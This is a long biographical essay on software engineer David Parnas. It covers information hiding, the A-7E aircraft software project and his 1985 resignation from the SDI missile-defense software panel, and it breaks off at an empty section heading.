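# David Parnas: software engineer, originator of information hiding and critic of the Strategic Defense Initiative

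## From electrical engineering to information hiding, 1957–1972

David Lorge Parnas, born on 10 February 1941, is a software engineer and Canadian citizen who has taught at universities in the United States, Germany, Canada and Ireland. Programmers know him chiefly for information hiding, the rule that a large program should be divided into parts so that only one part depends on any given design decision that is likely to change. He became more widely known in 1985, when he resigned from a Pentagon advisory panel because he believed nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software for President Reagan's missile defense.

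Parnas came to software from electrical engineering. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he went from the Bronx High School of Science to the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh in 1957 and earned a bachelor's degree (1961), a master's (1964) and a doctorate (1965) there, all in electrical engineering. He spent one autumn of those years at the University of Michigan. Everard Williams and Alan Perlis, one of the designers of the programming language Algol, supervised his doctorate. Parnas then taught at the University of Maryland in 1965–66 and at Carnegie until 1969. Several of his papers from those years deal with simulation, which lets a designer try out a computer system as a program before anyone builds it.

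### Philips, 1969–70

In 1969 Parnas took a year's leave to advise Philips-Electrologica, a Dutch computer maker, in Apeldoorn. He wanted to see whether his ideas about simulation would work in industry, but he never found out. In *The Secret History of Information Hiding*, Parnas (2002) recalled that his training had led him to assume that engineers build complex products from components with simple connections. In Apeldoorn he found that programmers could not say what a component of a program was. He told his supervisor that the design of a new product was not "clean" or "beautiful" in the way the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's programs were. When the supervisor replied that they were engineers, not artists, and asked what criterion he was using, Parnas could not give one.

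Then, at lunch one day, Jan, who was writing a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine instructions), asked Johan, the database expert, what it meant to "open" a file, because his compiler had to generate the code for it. Johan took a paper napkin and drew the file's control block, the small table in memory where the system keeps its facts about a file, field by field. Parnas objected, and they told him he was in the way. Someone punched two holes in the napkin and put it in a binder, and members of the compiler team made copies. Months later, Johan's side changed the format of the control block, and nobody updated the napkin. When the two products were combined, they did not work, and each further change to the format meant changing both.

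Parnas had already told this story differently in *Successful Software Engineering Research* (1998). There he warned his colleagues at the table that the data structure was likely to change, which is most of the later principle. In the 2002 version he could give no reason at all, and he admits that Jan had a point, since the compiler writers did need *something*. Both versions are his own recollections from about thirty years later. The 2002 version fits better with his description of how slowly he got from the lunch to the published idea.

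### What a module is

The troubles at Apeldoorn were common. The NATO Science Committee had sponsored a conference on them at Garmisch, Germany, in October 1968, and sponsored another in Rome a year later. The two reports, Naur and Randell's *Software Engineering* (1969) and Buxton and Randell's *Software Engineering Techniques* (1970), helped make "software engineering" the name of a field. The name came from a complaint that large programs arrived late, cost more than planned and were hard to correct. It hinted at a remedy, that programmers should work with the knowledge and discipline people expect of other engineers.

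Parnas drew the boundary of the field in his own way. In 1975 Parnas, in *Software Engineering or Methods for the Multi-Person Construction of Multi-Version Programs*, defined software engineering as programming where more than one person builds or uses the program, or where it will exist in more than one version. Someone who writes a program alone, for private use, never has to divide the work or tell a colleague what to expect. Everyone else does, and Parnas's vocabulary is about that:

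- A *module* is a part of a program that one programmer or group can take away and write as a separate piece of work. It need not be a subroutine, a named stretch of code that other code can call.
- An *interface* is everything that the writers of other modules may assume about a module. The format on Johan's napkin became part of one the moment Jan's team relied on it.
- A *specification* is a precise statement of what a module must do, without saying how.

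Parnas described writing specifications as walking a tightrope. A specification must include enough information for other programmers to write an efficient program, but they will use any surplus, and the program will then acquire connections that its designer never intended.

### Two ways to build an index

Parnas returned to Pittsburgh in 1970 as an associate professor at what was by then Carnegie-Mellon University. He presented his first paper on information hiding, "Information Distribution Aspects of Design Methodology", at the 1971 congress of the computing federation IFIP in Ljubljana. The paper argued that information, as it spreads, creates almost invisible connections between modules that are supposed to be independent. "On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules" (Parnas 1972) presented the remedy in six pages built around one example.

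The example is a program that makes a KWIC ("key word in context") index. It reads lines of text and makes every circular shift of each line by moving the first word to the end, over and over. Then it prints all the shifts of all the lines in alphabetical order, so that a reader can look up a line by any word in it. Take two lines, "time flies" and "old clocks stop". The first has two shifts, the second has three, and the index is:

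```
clocks stop old
flies time
old clocks stop
stop old clocks
time flies
```

Parnas concedes that a good programmer could write this in a week or two, but asks the reader to pretend it is a large project.

The first design follows the order of processing. An Input module reads the lines into memory, packing four characters into each machine word (the fixed-size unit of memory) and putting a special character after each word of text. It also keeps a list of where each line starts. With # as the special character, the lines "time flies" and "old clocks stop" are stored as `time#flies#old#clocks#stop#`, and the second line starts at character 12, counting from 1. The Circular Shift module produces pairs of numbers instead of copying text, each pair giving a line and a starting character: (1,1), (1,6), (2,12), (2,16), (2,23). The Alphabetizer reorders the pairs as (2,16), (1,6), (2,12), (2,23),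 (1,1). The Output module uses each pair to look up the text in memory and prints it. A Master Control module starts the other four in turn.

To print the shift at (2,16), the programmer who writes Output must know how the characters are packed, which character ends a word, and where line 2 begins and ends, so that she can go back for "old" after "stop". All of these details belong to the interface, and the groups must agree on them before any group can start. Parnas reports from small-scale trials that most programmers would divide the job in roughly this way, which amounts to drawing a flowchart and assigning its boxes to different groups.

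The second design has six modules, which are no longer defined by processing steps. Line Storage holds the text and provides functions for reading it. CHAR(1,2,1), for example, gives the first character of the second word of line 1, the "f" of "flies". How the module finds that character is its *secret*, the design decision that a module hides from all the others. The Circular Shifter provides similar functions for the shifts, as if they were all stored. CSCHAR(4,1,1) gives the first letter of the fourth shift, the "c" of "clocks stop old". The module may store that shift, store an index to it, or compute the letter on demand. The Alphabetizer provides a function ITH, and here ITH(1) is 4 because the fourth shift comes first alphabetically. Input, Output and Master Control do the same jobs as before, but through these functions.

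*On the criteria to be used in decomposing systems into modules* (Parnas, 1971), an earlier version of the paper, includes the full specifications. The Line Storage specification sets the maximum number of lines, words per line and characters per word. It defines what each function returns after which calls and which error routine runs when a caller requests a nonexistent line, but it does not describe the memory layout.

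The two programs could be identical once assembled, with the same tables and the same algorithms. They differ in who has to know what while people are writing and changing them. To show why that matters Parnas goes through five decisions that might well change, and the modules that each change would touch can be counted:

| Decision that changes | First design | Second design |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | 1 | 1 |
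| Keeping all lines in memory | all 5 | 1 |
| Packing four characters to a machine word | all 5 | 1 |
| Indexing the shifts instead of storing them | 3 | 1 |
| Alphabetizing everything once, before output begins | 2 | 1 |

(The fives take Parnas at his word that these changes reach every module. Master Control only starts the others, and without it the count is four.)

Under the principle of information hiding, the designer first lists the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then designs each module to hide one of them from the rest. Parnas thought flowcharts had worked well enough for programs of 5,000 to 10,000 instructions, but that for larger programs it was "almost always incorrect" to start from one. His more specific advice includes giving the format of control blocks its own module.

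Parnas adds a second example, a translator for a small language of text-replacement rules. His group had divided it according to design decisions, such as how to store the rules, how to apply one, and how to choose the next. They then noticed that the same division worked for both a compiler, which translates the rules into machine code beforehand, and an interpreter, which applies them one by one as it runs. With the usual division, they would have had to choose between the two at the start.

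Parnas argued by example, which limits how much he proved. He picked the program, both designs and the list of changes, and a design will look good against the changes it was built to absorb. He himself found two places where the information-hiding design exposed more than it should. In the 1972 paper he concedes that the Circular Shifter's specification fixes the order of the shifts unnecessarily, which rules out a version that produces them in alphabetical order, and he calls this a design error. Thirty years later he described the other, which he said had been noticed only once. Every module relies on the data being strings made of strings. Replacing each word with a number that preserves alphabetical order and sorting the numbers would be much faster, but would require changing more than one module.

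### The classroom experiment

Parnas also had some evidence from his students. *A Course on Software Engineering Techniques* describes an undergraduate course in which he handed out precise specifications and had several students write each module separately, using different methods. Any correct version of a module should then work with any correct versions of the others.

In the autumn of 1971 the project was the KWIC index. Twenty students wrote four versions of each of five modules, enough for 4⁵ = 1,024 different programs if every version had worked. Five versions failed to meet their specifications. The remaining 15 allowed 192 combinations, so two modules must have kept all four versions, one kept three, and two kept two (4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2). Graduate students who did not know the insides of any module assembled 25 of the combinations. Parnas reported in 1975 that all 25 ran; in his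 2002 account they ran "eventually". The students had not known which combinations to expect, and the testers changed nothing inside the modules except to cut excessive requests for memory.

Only 25 of the 192 combinations were tested, but each test used five modules, so the average module ran in about eight different programs. Swapping one version of a module for another with different internals is the kind of change that the paper's method is meant to confine. With one very minor exception, Parnas could trace every failure in the projects to a programming error in a single module, whereas in previous courses he could not tell whose misunderstanding was to blame. Students with experience of systems programming did no better than the others.

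No class built the first design for comparison, though, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not whether it works better. In *Some conclusions from an experiment in software engineering techniques*, Parnas (1972) called it "completely uncontrolled", described the programmers as generally inexperienced and poor, and wrote that the numbers "have no real value" except as an illustration. He still considered the results a drastic improvement on the state of the art. The program was also tiny, and it was left to the later A-7E aircraft project to test whether the method would work with hundreds of changeable decisions.

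### Efficiency and other limits

The obvious objection to the second design is that it would be slow. Printing the sample index requires fetching 57 letters. If the Circular Shifter works on demand, each letter takes one call to CSCHAR and another to CHAR, for a total of 114 calls, not counting those needed for sorting. In the first design, control passes between modules only a handful of times. Calls were slow on the machines of 1972, and Parnas agreed that a careless implementation would be much less efficient.

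Parnas responded by dropping the assumption that a module must be a set of subroutines in the finished program. Programmers would write as if they were calling functions, and a tool would insert a function's code directly at the point of use wherever that was more efficient. The boundaries between modules might then appear only in the version that people read, not in the running program. This was a sound reply in principle, and compilers now routinely make such insertions, but most programmers in 1972 did not have such a tool. Parnas later granted that simple-minded implementations had produced very inefficient programs and made the idea look impractical.

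By 1975 Parnas had also found a limit to information hiding that no tool would remove. His group was designing a family of operating systems for many kinds of machine, so it was natural to hide the differences between the machines. Their first machine, a PDP-11, had no special instructions for input and output, but machines like the IBM 360 did, and hiding those instructions made the system inefficient. "Not everything can be hidden!" he wrote. Errors were also a problem, because the natural way to describe a fault inside a module is in terms of the module's secrets, and passing that description on reveals them.

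### Cohesion, coupling and the fate of the idea

The 1972 paper uses neither "cohesion" nor "coupling", though people often credit it with the advice that modules should have high cohesion and low coupling. Both terms come from nearly ten years of separate research by Larry Constantine, which *Structured design* (Stevens, Myers and Constantine, 1974) presented. Coupling measures how strongly a connection ties one module to another, and cohesiveness measures how closely the elements inside a module belong together, on a scale of six grades from "coincidental" to "functional". The aims overlap a good deal with Parnas's, but Stevens and colleagues define a module as a named run of program statements, in practice a subroutine. They also place modules made by cutting up a flowchart, which Parnas advised against, second from the top of their scale.

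The paper uses the phrase "information hiding", in quotation marks, as the criterion for the second design, though Parnas, misremembering, wrote in 2002 that it never used the phrase.

The journal first rejected the paper because of a one-line review by someone who wrote that Parnas obviously did not know what he was talking about "because nobody does it that way". Parnas pointed out that he had presented the method as new, and the editor gave in. At Philips, the accepted cure for software problems had been to make all design information available to everyone, nearly the opposite of what he proposed. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks called the proposal a recipe for disaster, according to Parnas, but took this back in the anniversary edition twenty years later.

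Researchers quickly came to accept information hiding. SRI International, a research institute in California, built a development method on what it called "Parnas-modules", a name it used until Parnas asked for a more descriptive one. Parnas's examples had only one copy of each hidden data structure, though a programmer may want many. Barbara Liskov and John Guttag, among others, corrected what Parnas calls an important oversight, and this led to abstract data types, which a program can use only through a fixed set of operations. Object-oriented languages, which bundle data with the operations on them, make hiding easier, but Parnas thought they also distracted people, who came to believe that using such a language would by itself give them a good design.

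In 2002 Parnas concluded that industry had mostly not applied information hiding. He partly blamed the way programmers are taught, and partly habit. He could warn a class against starting from a flowchart and watch the students do it an hour later. He also noted that new products usually extend old ones and inherit their interfaces. Even a good structure decays when nobody has explained it to the people who maintain the program. He recalled praising one design to a listener who replied, "Oh, too bad we changed it." These are all personal observations. Another of his reasons is perhaps the most convincing because it doesn't assume that anyone is ignorant. The group that writes a program pays for the time it takes to work out what is likely to change, but the savings often go to a different group with a different budget.

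Information hiding has outlasted the computers it was devised for. A 2016 blog essay on the Ljubljana paper, *Information distribution aspects of design methodology*, suggests reading "microservice" wherever Parnas wrote "module". A microservice is a small program that runs on its own and that other programs call over a network, usually with one team in charge of it. The essay highlights Parnas's claim that telling other teams how such a part works inside is actively harmful. Running the service across a network hides some of its workings, since outsiders cannot reach into its memory, but another team can still rely on a data format or response time that nobody promised them.

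## Testing the method on a Navy aircraft, 1973–1985

In 1973 Parnas left Pittsburgh for the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany, where he led a research group on operating systems. He moved to the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in 1976 and to the University of Victoria in British Columbia in 1982. He also worked for the US Navy during these years. He lists himself as a consultant to the Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) in Washington from 1972 and as half-time head of its software engineering research section from 1979 to 1982. In those three years he also worked half-time at IBM's Federal Systems Division. He continued to work on NRL's project from Victoria.

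His Navy work began in 1971, when he reviewed the design of a new computer. He found it "incredibly inept", he recalled in Peace Magazine's *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), and joined NRL scientists in trying to stop it. Contractors and civil servants expected the computer to advance their careers, and it took several years to convince senior officers that it was a waste of money.

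By the late 1970s academics took ideas like information hiding for granted, but programmers, especially on military systems, worked much as before. According to Parnas's *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), the managers of NRL and of the Naval Weapons Center at China Lake, California, asked him in 1977 to help close this gap. He was to build a second version of a working Navy program for comparison with the original. He told Peace Magazine that he began in 1978, but the earlier date is more likely, since the group had finished a 523-page document by November 1978. The work became known as the Software Cost Reduction (SCR) project.

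*Specifying Software Requirements for Complex Systems* (Heninger, 1980) explains why the group chose to rebuild a program that already worked. Developers were reluctant to use the new methods because nobody had proved them on programs with tight limits on memory and time, and because some of the methods had no fully worked-out example to copy. An existing program gave the group a fixed target, since the new version had to do exactly what the old one did and pass the same acceptance tests. The group would then compare how much of the machine's resources each version needed and how easy each was to change.

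The group chose the program aboard the A-7E, a single-seat attack aircraft that flew from carriers. The software read the sensors, worked out position and speed, gave the pilot steering cues and calculated when to release weapons, but it did not fly the plane. It had about 12,000 instructions in assembly language, in which programmers write out each processor instruction, and it dealt with 22 devices. Its weapon calculations had to run 25 times a second. Bass (2003), in *A-7E Avionics System*, puts the memory at 32,000 words of 16 bits. This seems more plausible than Heninger's figure of 16K bytes, which would leave less than a byte and a half per instruction. The program's maintainers found it hard to change.

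### Program families and the "uses" relation

In the same years Parnas was extending information hiding from single programs to *program families*, his term for sets of programs with so much in common that it helps to study what they share before how they differ. Programmers often make a new version by editing the last one, and then have to apply every correction to each version by hand. Parnas wanted them to document the intermediate stages of a design. Anyone who needed a new version would then go back to the right stage and start from there, as Cunningham, Zhang and Liu explain in *Keeping Secrets within a Family*.

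"Designing Software for Ease of Extension and Contraction" (Parnas 1979) is about families of programs in which some members are cut-down versions of others. Parnas wrote it partly in response to complaints from teams that were running late, tried to release part of a system, and found that the part would not work until everything worked. He blamed how freely programmers used each other's programs. For example, an operating system's scheduler, which decides what task runs next, might store its data through the file system instead of having its own disk routines. That saves some code, but the scheduler then cannot work until the file system is finished.

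To control this he defined a relation between programs. Program A *uses* program B if A may need a correct version of B in order to do what A's specification requires. Mostly a program uses the programs that it calls, but the two can come apart:

- If A's specification only requires it to call B under certain conditions, A has done its job once it makes the call, even if B is faulty or missing. B might be an error handler. A calls B but does not use it.
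- Most programs depend on the routine that handles interrupts, the signals by which devices break into whatever is running. If that routine leaves the processor in a bad state, they fail. They use it but never call it.

Parnas requires that the relation contain no loops, which makes it possible to sort the programs into levels. Level 0 holds the programs that use no others, level 1 holds those that use only programs at level 0, and so on. Each level, together with everything below it, is a system that developers can test and perhaps deliver. A smaller subset consists of the programs a customer needs and every program that those use, directly or indirectly. In Parnas's example of a system that stores and prints addresses, a customer with one fixed address format can leave out the programs that interpret descriptions of formats.

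Sometimes two programs would each be simpler if they could use the other. In such cases Parnas split one of them, say B, so that A used the lower half of B and the upper half of B used A. He called this "sandwiching", and it meant that the parts of one module could sit on several levels.

Deciding which programs may use which others is harder. Parnas would let program A use program B only if this made A essentially simpler, B did not become much more complex because it could not use A, B would be useful to somebody without A, and A would not be useful to anybody without B. The last two conditions require the designer to predict which subsets people will want. Parnas knew that asking them was not enough, because users overstate their needs and the smallest useful subset is usually a program that nobody would request.

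### Writing down the requirements

Paul Clements, who worked on the SCR project, recalls in Bass's case study that Parnas asked the Navy for the A-7E's requirements document. The reply was "*What* requirements document?" The group had to write one to know when the new program was finished.

This was surprisingly difficult, although the program was in use on the aircraft and its maintainers were happy to help. According to Heninger, none of the existing documents was entirely accurate, different people gave different answers to the same question, and some answers came only from experiments with the program itself. Heninger, John Kallander, Parnas and John Shore condensed several shelves of material into the volume of November 1978. They wrote the table of contents before they looked at the A-7, so that they would not ask only the questions the available material could answer. Besides what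 the program had to do, the chapters covered how quickly and accurately it had to do it, what should happen when a sensor failed or the pilot entered invalid data, which parts should be easy to remove, and what was likely to change.

The document divides the computer's inputs and outputs into *data items*, one for each value that can change independently. The group filled in a form for each of the 70 inputs and 95 outputs. One input is the position of a six-way rotary switch on the panel of the inertial measurement set, which senses the aircraft's acceleration. Its form names the item /IMSMODE/, lists the six positions and their five-bit codes, and gives the machine instruction for reading the item. A comment adds that the computer reads "off" while the pilot is turning the switch between positions. Once someone had thought to ask what the computer reads at that moment, the group asked the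 same question about every switch. The bit codes appear only on the form, and the rest of the document uses the names, so a new switch with different codes would mean correcting one page.

The group wrote functions for the outputs, with exactly one function responsible for each output item. *Software Requirements for the A-7E Aircraft* (Alspaugh, Faulk and colleagues, 1992), the second release of the document, summarizes the method. The functions describe outputs in terms of the world outside the computer rather than the inputs. "Barometric altitude above 5,000 feet" is a *condition*, and the moment it becomes true or false is an *event*. The aircraft had at least five ways of working out its altitude, and choosing among them was up to the program's designers.

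Spelling out every combination of conditions would have made the functions unreadable, so the group defined *modes*. A mode is a named set of situations in which the system behaves alike, such as one way of navigating or of delivering a weapon. Modes come in classes. At any moment the system is in exactly one mode of each class, and events move it from one to another. Tables then give the value of an output for each mode. Here is an invented and much simplified one, for a warning light:

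| Mode | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | altitude 5,000 feet or less | altitude above 5,000 feet |
| Ground test | always | never |

A reviewer who knows nothing about aircraft can check that every mode has a row and that the entries in each row cover all cases without overlapping. A missing case is much harder to spot in several pages of prose.

### Replacing a sensor

The group then divided the program into modules. Heninger (by now Kathryn Britton) and Parnas described the division in a 35-page module guide of December 1981, written mainly to help maintainers find the modules that a change affects. The three top-level modules each hide a different kind of secret. The Hardware-Hiding Module hides the computer and the devices attached to it. The Behavior-Hiding Module hides the requirements, in particular the rules for what each output should be. The Software Decision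 Module hides choices that only programmers care about, such as algorithms and the physical models behind the calculations. The group kept subdividing the modules until each piece was small enough to rewrite from scratch if its programmer left.

If the Navy replaces the sensor for barometric altitude, a program can still calculate altitude from the new sensor's readings, but the units, bit codes, accuracy and timing may be different. In the redesigned program, only the Air Data Computer Module, one of the hardware-hiding modules, depends on these details. It reads the sensor and supplies an altitude. The Data Banker Module controls when that value is updated and passes it to the programs that need it. A program in the Behavior-Hiding Module works out what the pilot's head-up display should show, and another hardware-hiding module turns the result into signals for the display. Only the Air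 Data Computer Module has to be rewritten for the new sensor. If pilots want altitude presented differently, the change is made in the Behavior-Hiding Module.

This works only if the interface remains true of the new sensor. If other programmers have assumed an altitude reading accurate to ten feet and the new device is accurate only to fifty, hiding the bit codes won't help. Parnas's group therefore described each device interface twice. The first description listed in plain English their assumptions about every device of that kind, so that aviation experts who were not programmers could find the false ones. The second specified the operations that other programs could call, which could not imply any assumption missing from the first. *A Standard Organization for Specifying Abstract Interfaces* (Clements, Parker and colleagues, 1984) set out the group's common layout for these descriptions.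 Cunningham and colleagues found that few people had adopted the practice of describing an interface twice, and thought it deserved more attention.

### Parnas's verdict in 1985

When Parnas took stock in 1985, in an essay he wrote as part of his case against missile-defense software, the SCR project had been "expected to take two to four years" and was still going on. It rested on six precepts:

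1. Complete the requirements document before starting the design.
2. Divide the system into modules by information hiding before writing any code.
3. Give each module a precise, formal specification before writing any code.
4. Use formal methods to make the documentation precise.
5. Build real-time systems as a set of cooperating processes, each a simple sequence of steps with its own period and deadline.
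6. Write the code by the rules of structured programming, as taught by Harlan Mills.

Parnas said that his group had shown by example that the first four precepts work for military software. The group had not yet proved that the methods lead to reliable code within the limits of memory and running time. The first four precepts all produce documents, which practitioners already believed academics could write. Practitioners doubted that the programs would be small and fast enough, and after eight years Parnas could not yet tell them whether they would be.

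Parnas also acknowledged that the work had been hard, and that every precept was "easier to pronounce than to carry out". His example was the shape of the earth. A navigation program needs a mathematical model of it, and that model should be a module's secret because someone may later want a better one. But a good interface has to suit every model that might replace the present one, so its designer has to understand the alternatives. Nobody in the group had worked with such models, and nobody elsewhere had designed an interface of this kind. Parnas concluded that even with sound principles, designers need broad experience of similar systems, and that on a wholly new problem they will overlook some of the decisions they should hide.

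### Neither finished nor flown

The new program never flew. The group had planned to build it in stages, first a tiny subset to show that they could produce running code, then two larger ones, then the whole. The "uses" relation made these subsets easy to define. A seven-page table listed which programs each programmer was allowed to use. While the group was building the second subset, the managers concluded that they had learned most of what they wanted to know and that such a small staff could not realistically finish the rest. In 1987 the group demonstrated the second subset, which performed a useful navigation function and contained part of every second-level module. The project ended in December 1988, by which time the Navy was already retiring the A-7E.

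Clements reports that the subset met its deadlines, which answers half of the practitioners' doubt. It used more memory than the old program, which had been tuned by hand for years to save memory. He adds that the group found almost none of the usual errors when it put the modules together. This agrees with what Parnas had seen in his students' KWIC programs, though Clements was judging a project he had worked on.

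In 1998 the software engineer Robert Glass called the A-7E project a failure because the software never flew. Bass replied that Glass was judging research by commercial standards, and that hundreds of citations and the general acceptance of information hiding made the project a research success. Citations show that people found the work interesting, but the project had planned to test the method by comparing two complete programs, and it never had the second one. A University of Washington lecture slide, *The A-7 Project*, credits the project with a much better specification but notes that it gathered little data about actual changes. There was some, including a 1982 NRL report on three years of changes to the requirements document. But information hiding is supposed to make a working program cheaper to change over the years, and a program that never entered service could not show that.

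The requirements document did much better. Alspaugh and colleagues call it perhaps the most successful of the project's publications, judging by the interest in it and the number of copies requested. In the ten years to 1988 its details changed a great deal but its structure hardly changed, which is some evidence that its divisions were well chosen. Clements wrote in 2003 that engineers widely used documents of this style for real-time systems built into larger machines. Program families also caught on, under the name "software product lines". The "uses" relation caught on less. Essence of Software's *An idea you need to know*, a tutorial on the 1979 paper, ranks the paper's central idea among the most useful in software but also among the least well known.

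## The resignation from the missile-defense panel, 1985

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists for "the means of rendering these nuclear weapons impotent and obsolete". The research program that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), looked for ways to destroy Soviet missiles in flight with sensors and weapons on the ground and in orbit. Such a defense would also need *battle-management software* to detect an attack, predict where each missile was heading, tell warheads from decoys, assign targets to weapons and check whether each shot had hit.

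In May 1985 the Pentagon's Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) invited Parnas to join a panel advising it on missile-defense software. Mohr (1985) reported in the New York Times article *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* that the panel had nine members and paid $1,000 a day. Parnas went to the first meeting, thought the problem over, and sent eight short essays with his resignation on 28 June.

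His resignation letter is in a folder of White House papers, the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *CHRON September 1985 (3)* (1985). Parnas wrote that he was resigning because no system of the kind SDIO was considering could reach the stated goals, and because SDIO was the wrong organization to choose and manage the research. He would not "accept further payment for useless effort". He insisted that this was an engineering judgment. Unlike many academic critics of SDI, he had never objected to military research. He had worked on the A-7E, and he still held a secret clearance and advised the Navy.

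The objection was already public. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky recalls making it in The Atlantic that June, in what he believes was the first popular article on SDI's software problem. But Parnas had been on the panel, and his resignation made news. James Offutt, the SDIO official who received the letter, told Mohr it was "probably true" that current programming techniques would not be reliable. He said SDI was a research program and the panel's job was to explore new techniques. In September a member of the National Security Council staff passed the letter and essays to John Poindexter, the deputy national security adviser. American Scientist and then Communications of the ACM printed the essays in full, and on 3 December Parnas presented his case to a Senate subcommittee.

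### Why software is different

Parnas first asks why software fails even when very good programmers write it. Traditional engineers mostly build things that continuous functions describe, so a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output. An engineer who has measured how far a beam sags under ten tons and under eleven should be able to estimate how far it sags under ten and a half. A modest number of tests, together with the mathematics, therefore covers all the values in between.

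A program moves among discrete states. It may work on two neighboring inputs and fail completely on a third, because one changed bit can send it down a different branch. Because its behavior is not continuous, the only complete test is to try every case. Engineers could do that for the small digital devices that came before computers. Computer makers avoid having to test the whole machine this way by building hardware from many copies of small circuits, each simple enough to test exhaustively. Software has no such repetition. A program that reads two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need about 585 years.

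This overstates the contrast a little. An engineer can't tell from continuity alone how small a change has to be to be safe, and a beam can buckle suddenly. But engineers usually know roughly where such limits are, and Parnas limits his claim to components within their normal operating range.

Dividing a program into modules and describing it in mathematical logic both help, but neither replaces the continuity that other engineers rely on. The modules interact in more ways than anyone can follow, and the logical description of a program was often harder to understand than the program.

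People still rely on software every day, and Parnas explains this by calling programming "a trial and error craft". Programmers test their work, and users report the errors that the tests missed. A company releases a program when new errors turn up rarely enough for management to accept, even though no one knows that the program is correct. Finding the errors takes time and real use.

### Six properties of the SDI software

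Parnas lists six properties of the proposed software and draws a consequence from each:

1. **Unknown targets.** Software that aims weapons has assumptions about the enemy's weapons built into it, for instance in how it recognizes a target, how often it takes a reading and how it filters out noise. The enemy could change some of these characteristics on the day of the battle.
2. **Unpredictable failures.** The computers would form a network, and an attacker would destroy or jam parts of it. Parnas had seen programs survive the loss of components only where past experience showed which failures to expect, failures were rare and independent of each other, there was spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. SDI met none of these conditions.
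3. **No realistic test.** Even a minor change to an aircraft's software requires extensive ground tests and then flight tests, and errors still show up in combat. Nobody could stage a full nuclear attack to test SDI.
4. **No time for repair.** The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to fix software, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile attack might be over in half an hour.
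5. **Hard deadlines.** Designers of such systems usually work out the heaviest possible load in advance and build a schedule for it into the program. Here the load would depend on the number and type of targets, and the computing power available would depend on what the enemy had already destroyed.
6. **Unprecedented size.** The software would have to tie together many sensors and weapons, most with large programs of their own, and different groups would keep changing those programs for years after deployment.

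From these Parnas concludes that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". He is claiming that no one could know the software would work, not that it would certainly fail. It might even work the first time. But in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, Parnas (1986) called Reagan's goal laudable and argued that an untrustworthy defense could not achieve it, because the United States would still have to rely on the threat of retaliation. At a debate at Stanford on 19 December 1985, he also argued that the Soviets would have to plan as if the defense did work, and that their response would be bad for the United States, according to notes in Arms-Discussion Digest (1985), an electronic newsletter. The note-taker belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group critical of SDI, and warned readers that his account might be biased.

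Parnas did not think his own methods would help enough. He had learned from the A-7E project that they depend on experience with similar systems, and nobody had experience with anything like SDI. "I am not a modest man", he wrote, but he said he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and he did not expect another 20 years of research to change this.

### Artificial intelligence, automatic programming and proofs

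Some people hoped that newer techniques would do what ordinary programming could not. Parnas thought the hopes for artificial intelligence came partly from using one name for two things. He used "AI-1" to mean the use of computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. The problems that fit this definition change over time. People in the Middle Ages thought arithmetic took intelligence, but now it is considered mechanical. He used "AI-2" to mean heuristic or rule-based programming, in which developers ask human experts for their rules of thumb and encode them. A speech recognizer built on probability theory is AI-1 but not AI-2.

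Parnas had seen outstanding AI-1 work, but it relied on careful study of each problem, as other good science does, and he found no special methods in it that SDI could borrow. He called AI-2 "dangerous" because the rules that people give turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate, and developers add another whenever they meet a case that the old ones do not cover. The resulting program's behavior is hard to predict, and "one never knows when the program will fail." He had read that the success story everyone cited, a program that chose configurations for VAX computers, had become a maintenance nightmare. SDI also had the more basic problem that no human expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight, so there was nobody to ask for the rules.

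In automatic programming, a person writes a specification and the computer produces the program. Parnas traced the phrase to a 1940s paper by Saul Gorn, who used it for a system that let programmers type a code such as CLA instead of punching a paper tape by hand. Parnas wrote that the term had since been a euphemism for using a higher-level language than programmers had at the time. Writing a specification that lists the steps to take is already programming, and Parnas expected a program generated from any other kind of specification to be far too slow for SDI's deadlines.

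A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification. Researchers working on such proofs considered 500 lines a large program, and the proofs Parnas had seen were for programs well under that length. The government's Fletcher report had estimated that SDI would need 6 to 10 million instructions. The software also had to keep working with part of its equipment destroyed. In 20 years, Parnas had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure, and that proof rested on extremely unrealistic assumptions. SDI also had no specification to prove a program against, and any specification written for it could be wrong.

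### The telephone network

John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and a founder of artificial intelligence research, thought the critics were going beyond their competence to help the campaign against SDI. In a letter of 31 July 1985, McCarthy (1985) pointed to the program AT&T had introduced when the country changed to electronic telephone switching. It had 50 million lines and 14,000 interconnections, compared with an estimated 4,500 interconnections for SDI, and it had worked from the moment AT&T turned it on. He added that programmers could prove parts of the SDI software correct and test the whole in simulated battles harsher than a real one. McCarthy also drafted a group *Statement on SDI* (1985), which denied that any principle of computer science limited how many correct lines people could write.

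He was right about that. Parnas had no theorem, only long experience and a set of unusually bad conditions. The telephone example is weaker than it looks. In *Computing for SDI* (1985), a set of drafts from a few days earlier, McCarthy had put AT&T's program at 10 million instructions, only about as long as SDI's. The same drafts credit Robert Jastrow, a physicist who campaigned for SDI, with suggesting that people had already tackled problems of comparable length and complexity. Jastrow's claim set off an argument in Arms-Discussion Digest. One reader thought the telephone system might well be more complex than SDI would ever be. Another, who had heard stories of the system's failures from a friend at Bell, said it seemed reliable because a caller who got cut off in Manhattan had no way of knowing that 25,000 other calls had been cut off too.

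Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president of Bell Laboratories, gave the Senate subcommittee a better version of the argument. He said critics were wrong to demand perfect software, since a large network can compensate for errors and be more reliable than its parts (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). Parnas replied that people use the telephone system all the time and that it has no enemy trying to make it fail. Engineers find a network's faults through heavy daily use, which SDI would not have had.

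### The Eastport proposal

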